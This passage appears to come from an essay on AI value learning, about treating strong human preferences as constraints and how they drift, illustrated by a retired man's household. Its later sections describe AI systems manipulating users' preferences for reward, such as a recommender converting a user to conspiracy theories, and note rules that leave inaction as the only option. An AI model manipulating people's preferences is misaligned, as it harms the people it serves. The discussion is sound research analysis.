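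The formula treats δ as the same for every pair, which conflicts with most of the evidence on repeated choices. Even careful people often contradict themselves on close calls, and active learning tends to select those pairs, so it could make a careful person look careless. Repeating both close and lopsided pairs would avoid this and provide the missing evidence on whether clear preferences last. Some repeats should come within the same session and others weeks later.

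If people can answer "undecided", they don't have to invent a preference. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators compared 120 pairs of AI answers and could call a tie. Among the five annotators whose labels the researchers kept, 63% of disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who preferred one answer. When both preferred one, they mostly agreed on which. Without the tie option, some of those ties would have become arbitrary votes and made the annotators look more opposed than they were.

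Developers then have to decide what a tie means. Kaufmann and colleagues discard ties, while Afsharrad and colleagues use them as evidence of a small gap. Using ties keeps more information, but Afsharrad and colleagues' middle label covers both "equal" and "unsure". Someone who finds two answers equally good needs no further questions, while someone who can't judge a medical answer may form a strong preference once a doctor explains it. An undecided person may also have a leaning they think too slight to act on, as the kidney experiments with a coin flip showed.

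Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping inconsistent annotators altogether would change the verdicts as well as reduce the noise. In their data on harmful requests, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. The consistent annotators may have had firmer views, or they may have rated nearly everything close to 100, which leaves little room to vary. Either way, an assistant trained only on their labels would probably refuse more often.

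## Treating large-margin preferences as constraints on an AI system

Under a reward model, a large enough gain in one respect can make up for a loss in another. A value learner could instead treat large-margin preferences as constraints, which no gain elsewhere can outweigh, and allow trade-offs only among the rest.

Suppose such a system manages the household of a retired man. He would much rather stay in his house than move to a flat near his daughter, by a margin of 3. He slightly prefers his electricity supplier to a cheaper one, by a margin of 0.5. (One unit is the standard deviation of his own occasion noise.) The system would proceed as follows:

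1. Estimate the margin of each preference and the likely error in the estimate.
2. Compute the chance that the preference will have reversed by a chosen date.
3. If that chance is below a threshold, such as 1%, rule out every action that goes against the preference.
4. Trade the remaining preferences off against each other.

The chance in step 2 is

chance of reversal = Φ( −m / √(e² + v·t) )

Here m is the estimated margin, e is its standard error, and v·t is the variance that drift adds by the chosen date. The formula leaves out occasion noise, because a contrary answer on a bad morning doesn't mean the man has stopped wanting to stay. In the table, e is 0.5.

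| Margin | Drift variance 1 | Drift variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (electricity supplier) | 33% | 40% |
| 3 (house) | 0.4% | 7% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 0.8% |

With a drift variance of 1, the man's wish to stay in the house qualifies as a constraint and the supplier remains negotiable. With a drift variance of 4, his wish to stay no longer qualifies, although it is just as strong. If drift adds a variance of 1 each year, the two columns correspond to one year and four years ahead, and his wish to stay qualifies for about 17 months. A preference needs a margin of 2.6 to qualify for one year, 4.8 for four years and 9.4 for sixteen.

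The chosen date should therefore match how long the effects of an action last. The system could turn down this year's offers for the house without troubling him, but it shouldn't sign a contract that ties him to the house for four years.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula covers drift but not directed revision. Suppose the man has a 5% chance of falling on the stairs this year, and a fall would shift his preference 4 units towards the flat. His chance of reversal then rises from 0.4% to 4.4%, well above the threshold. To apply the rule properly, the system would have to forecast such shifts for each person, which is much harder than estimating drift.

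An error of 0.5 is also optimistic, since repeating a question reveals little about the size of a strong preference. The largest estimates tend to be too large because of regression to the mean. If the man's true margins are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best guess after an estimate of 3 is only 2.4. The chance that he reverses his preference within a year is then 1.4%, so the house is no longer protected.

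If a system held 100 constraints as secure as this one, and the underlying preferences drifted independently, it would have about a 31% chance of being wrong about at least one within a year.

### Extrapolated wishes and weighted preferences

Researchers have given extra influence to strong preferences before, though not in quite this way. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He described three quantities that should make the AI more cautious about such predictions:

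- **Spread** is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to you as you are now.

The constraint rule's chance of reversal most closely matches Yudkowsky's "spread", and the rule has no equivalent of his "muddle". Yudkowsky also gave weight to strength, so a strong, consistent preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He wanted it to be easier for predicted wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves will probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists, but not to fill our lives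 with it now.

However, Yudkowsky would count a preference's strength only after the AI has corrected for ignorance and error, so he did not propose to protect the strong preferences people have today. If a man insists on box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in Yudkowsky's sense he wants box B, however firmly he insists. Yudkowsky called the three quantities ad hoc. In the same essay he made his rules about agreement and influence optional, because they might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, presents the idea as suitable only for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets.

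Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, starts from a person's current preferences. He proposes to build a utility function from partial preferences, in which someone compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. He weights each one by its intensity. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, then raise or lower these weights. If someone wishes she were more generous, her generous impulses would count for more. But a weak meta-preference, such as a vague wish to live by some formal code, need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

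Armstrong adds up the weighted preferences, so a strong one counts for more in the total but doesn't rule anything out. In practice this may be enough. If a clumsy combination of someone's views on pain and autonomy favoured killing everyone, her strong preference against that should correct the result. Armstrong also separates how strong a preference feels from how far to trust it. He would give less weight to answers about extreme and unfamiliar situations, such as what we should do if plants were conscious, even when the person is certain of them. The constraint rule could do the same by assuming a larger estimation error for such answers.

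### Strong prejudices

Suppose the retired man prefers, by a margin of 5, never to rent his spare room to an immigrant. On the figures above, this prejudice would qualify as a constraint even over four years, but his wish to stay in his own home would not.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how AI assistants could entrench old values across a whole society. In their model, each person has an assistant that keeps a record of the person's values, and using the assistant pulls the person back towards that record. Meanwhile, circumstances change at a steady speed, and so do the values that would serve people best. In the simplest version, with one person and one assistant, the person eventually trails behind by a constant distance:

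lag = speed of change × (α + λ) / (λ·w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast its record updates, and w is how fast the person learns from experience. With the default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the person is 40 steps behind. She would be 20 steps behind without the pull and 120 behind with α = 0.5. A fixed constraint is like a record that never updates (λ = 0), and the lag grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

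The person may not notice the assistant's effect, because the distance between her values and its record depends on λ but not on α. A strong pull moves her back without making the assistant seem less in tune with her. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

Tomašev and colleagues assume in their model that assistants pull people backwards, and they measure success by how well people fit their circumstances. By that measure, a lone opponent of slavery in a slaveholding town would be badly adapted. The researchers say that they are not making ethical claims and that resisting society is sometimes morally necessary. They suggest that the assistant pull less, and perhaps update its record faster, when a person's values are far from what circumstances require. But the assistant would then have to know which values circumstances require, and people disagree about that.

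The best reply to the problem of prejudice is to limit what a constraint can cover. A constraint might protect what happens to a person's own body, home and plans, but not their wishes about how others should live. Armstrong similarly suggests removing preferences for other people to be worse off before combining everyone's utilities, and filtering out moral views that rest on factual errors. This limit is hard to apply to the spare room, which is part of the man's home but also somewhere another person could live.

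The size of the margin can't determine which preferences an AI system should treat as constraints. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers should limit how far AI systems change people's preferences, but concede that leaving people alone is the wrong standard where their preferences already reflect discrimination, addiction or violence.

### Exaggeration and the missing common unit

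If an AI system protects large-margin preferences, people have a reason to exaggerate theirs. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied what happens when annotators try to steer the finished system towards their own preferences. In their example, one annotator who disagrees with the rest gains influence by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. In the worst case, this annotator can remove almost all the benefit to the group.

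They also prove that with k annotators, a method that always makes honesty the best strategy can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare, unless the problem has some special structure.

Their compromise uses the median of the annotators' estimated preferences, with a cautious allowance for error. Suppose five people report margins of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. If the last person claims 40 instead, the average rises from 2.4 to 9.6, but the median stays at 2. Under some further assumptions, this method leaves little to gain from lying and approaches the best outcome as the number of people and the amount of data increase. But the median would also stay at 2 if the last person's margin really were 40. The method discourages exaggeration by ignoring how strongly an unusual person feels, even though the constraint rule was meant to respect such strong feelings.

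A developer could instead infer margins from choices that require people to give something up. People who claimed that their protected values had no limit still accepted small risks to them, so the developer need not take such claims literally. Giving each person a fixed number of constraints would also help, because anyone who used one on a trivial wish would have to leave something else unprotected.

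Margins also have no common unit across people. The rule partly avoids this problem because the chance of reversal does not depend on the unit. Multiplying a person's margin, estimation error and drift all by ten leaves that chance unchanged. The system can therefore decide which of a person's preferences to protect without comparing her margins with anyone else's.

But the rule then favours steady people over passionate ones. A woman whose feelings are strong but change often may get no protection, while her calmer neighbour gets it for something he cares about much less.

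When one person's wish has to give way to another's, developers have to compare how strong the two wishes are. In *combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers weighting each person's utilities by some measure of intensity and adding them up. One argument against this is that many people have preferences about how others behave, such as wanting them to adopt a particular religion. A sufficiently intense believer could then outweigh the wishes of the people he wants to convert. Developers also can't get the comparison from an ordinary reward model, because the gaps between its scores can reflect how much people agree instead of how strongly they feel.

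### When every option breaks a constraint

If two patients desperately want to live and only one kidney is available, the system can't satisfy both preferences. Even without direct conflicts, constraints can rule out most proposals. Suppose 1,000 people have 20 constraints each, and any given proposal has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of violating each one. Only about 14% of proposals would satisfy all 20,000 constraints.

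The same problem can arise within one person whose preferences may change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers a rule that lets an AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. In several of its examples, doing nothing is the only option the rule allows. The paper suggests this might be a reason to ask whether to build the system at all.

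The most practical reply is to write constraints as limits on what the system may do, not as outcomes it must secure. The system can then always comply by doing nothing, much as a doctor can respect every refusal of treatment but can't grant every request. But doing nothing still harms patients if a donated kidney goes to waste. Where refusing to act would be worse than breaking a constraint, people need a procedure for choosing what to do, and measuring the margins more precisely won't provide one. Hospitals already have such procedures for allocating organs.

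### Close calls that matter

Suppose the retired man's daughter is deciding whether to leave her orchestra to care for him, and she leans towards staying by a margin of 0.2. The constraint rule treats her choice as even less important than her father's choice of electricity supplier, so the system might decide it based on a small discount on a home-care service.

Philosophers have explained such choices in ways that a single utility scale leaves out. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, and therefore no correct set of weights. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* likewise objects that utility functions neglect the possibility that values are incommensurable. If they are, the daughter's 0.2 may still predict her choice, but it doesn't measure how much better one life would be than the other.

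Ruth Chang, another philosopher, argues that some options are on a par. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines parity as a relation between values that are comparable in significance, although none is better than, worse than or equal to another. One sign of parity is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. If the daughter were indifferent, an extra $50 a month from the orchestra should decide it, but it doesn't, just as the bell on the bicycle didn't help the child choose between it and the pony.

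A strong preference also survives small improvements to the other option, so this test works only for someone who can't already say which option she prefers. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a driving algorithm that chooses the same option every time, even after small improvements to either one, probably because it ranks that option higher.

Chang proposes that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input. A system using the constraint rule could do this by also checking how much the person stands to lose either way. If the margin is small and both losses are large, the system would leave the decision to her. When a choice affects several people with different interests, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* treats it as a political question, and one person's answer would not be enough.

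### Small concessions and shifting preferences

A series of trades can leave a person worse off even if each is worth making on its own. Suppose the system offers the retired man 30 services, such as delivered meals, a driver and a nurse with her own key. Each saves him 0.2 units of trouble but takes away a little independence, and n services together take away 0.02·n² units. One service takes away only 0.02 units, so it is clearly worth having. All 30 save him 6 units of trouble and take away 18 units of independence. The net loss of 12 is four times the margin that protects his house, but a system that evaluated each service as if it were the only one would recommend them all.

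A system that kept a running total would stop after five services, because the sixth would lose 0.22 and save only 0.2. This works if the man's preferences stay the same. But after five services he may be used to being helped, and so mind the sixth less than he once would have. The system's earlier actions would then have made its later ones more acceptable to him.

Carroll and colleagues show how an AI could exploit such changes. In one example, a recommendation system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, converting him produces a net gain after three steps.

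Scoring everything by a person's original preferences can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds he dislikes the life, but the AI keeps pushing him to continue. If Bob were already a believer at the start, the same approach would keep him one and draw him back if he began to doubt.

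"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways to decide which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve when those preferences change. One of them serves a single privileged set, as coherent extrapolated volition does. Each of the eight can either reward the system for influencing people in ways they may not want or make it too cautious to be useful.

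A constraint rule would add incentives to change people's preferences. The system could remove a constraint by weakening a strong preference until it falls below the threshold, or make a convenient weak preference permanent by strengthening it. It could also change a strong preference indirectly by working on the smaller opinions behind it, as in the Swedish election study. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a system trained to earn approval might learn to shift people toward preferences that make them easier to please.

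The best defence is to separate measurement from persuasion. Developers could estimate margins before the system has had much influence, or forecast how they would change without it, and never reward the system for moving them. Kanwal and Tran would also cap how far a person's preferences may move from where they would have been under a comparison policy, such as minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. They call this cap a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the total distance at each step, so small nudges can't add up to more than the cap. A separate budget limits the sum of these distances over time.

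These limits depend on a comparison that nobody can observe, since the same person can't live both with and without the assistant. They could also prevent welcome changes. A good therapist may change someone's preferences a lot, and a limit tight enough to stop a manipulator could also stop the therapist.

### Defaults, questions and room to reflect

A developer could keep the margins but treat a strong preference as a default instead of a fixed constraint. The system would override it only on strong evidence that the person has changed. After a year with drift of 1, the odds against the retired man having changed his mind about the house are about 273 to 1. To be 95% sure that he had, the system would need evidence about 5,200 times as likely if he had changed his mind as if he hadn't. For the electricity supplier, evidence 39 times as likely would be enough. The evidence required therefore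 rises smoothly with the margin, without a jump at 1%.

Suppose the man says that he wants to move. If he still preferred the house, noise would make him say so about once in 740 times. Assuming he would certainly say so if he had changed his mind, his statement raises the chance that he has changed it from 0.4% to 73%. If he says it again a week later, the chance is above 99.9%, provided that he isn't still in the same bad mood or under pressure from the same relative. So the system can take his word fairly quickly while giving little weight to weaker signs, such as his looking at pictures of flats.

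A high burden of proof would be wrong when a person is withdrawing permission for something done to them. English law makes an advance refusal of treatment easier to withdraw than to make, and an AI system could make it just as easy for people to tell it to stop.

Asking again is even safer when an act is irreversible. The system should ask if the chance that he would change his answer, times the harm of a mistake, exceeds the bother of being asked. Suppose it is about to turn down the last available flat near the daughter, and losing the flat by mistake would be 1,000 times as bad as being asked. Even a 0.4% chance that he would change his answer gives an expected loss of about 4 times the bother of the question, so the system should ask even though the margin is large. If his answer has changed, the system could also ask why, which would help with a problem Keswani and colleagues raise,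 how to tell moral change from noise.

But a system that acts thousands of times a day can't ask about everything, and someone with advanced dementia may be unable to answer. Kanwal and Tran also point out that asking about a preference helps to form it, so an assistant that asks the man every week about moving may be making him want to move.

The remaining alternative is to protect people's ability to reflect instead of their current preferences. The system would give accurate information, avoid pressure, leave people time to decide, and keep options open where it is unsure what they want. Kanwal and Tran similarly say that a system should not worsen factual errors that shape people's preferences, and that it should do more to preserve someone's future choices the less certain it is of what she wants. Yudkowsky also wanted his AI to leave options open where humanity's future wishes were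 unpredictable, and to call a programmer or shut down safely if those wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate.

This approach allows for changes that can't be predicted from current margins. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change people in ways they can't foresee. They also cite Richard Pettigrew's view that a rational choice should give some weight to a person's past, present and expected future values. A system that learned only from past choices would give no weight to expected future values.

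A system that protects people's reflection must still judge which influences are pressure and which are help. It also can't guarantee what people will conclude, and someone may think carefully and decide that his prejudice was right. The retired man may not want to reflect at all. Like the dog owner who refuses to consider offers, he may have decided years ago to stay in his house so that he could stop thinking about it. A system that kept reopening the question for the sake of his autonomy would be ignoring that decision.
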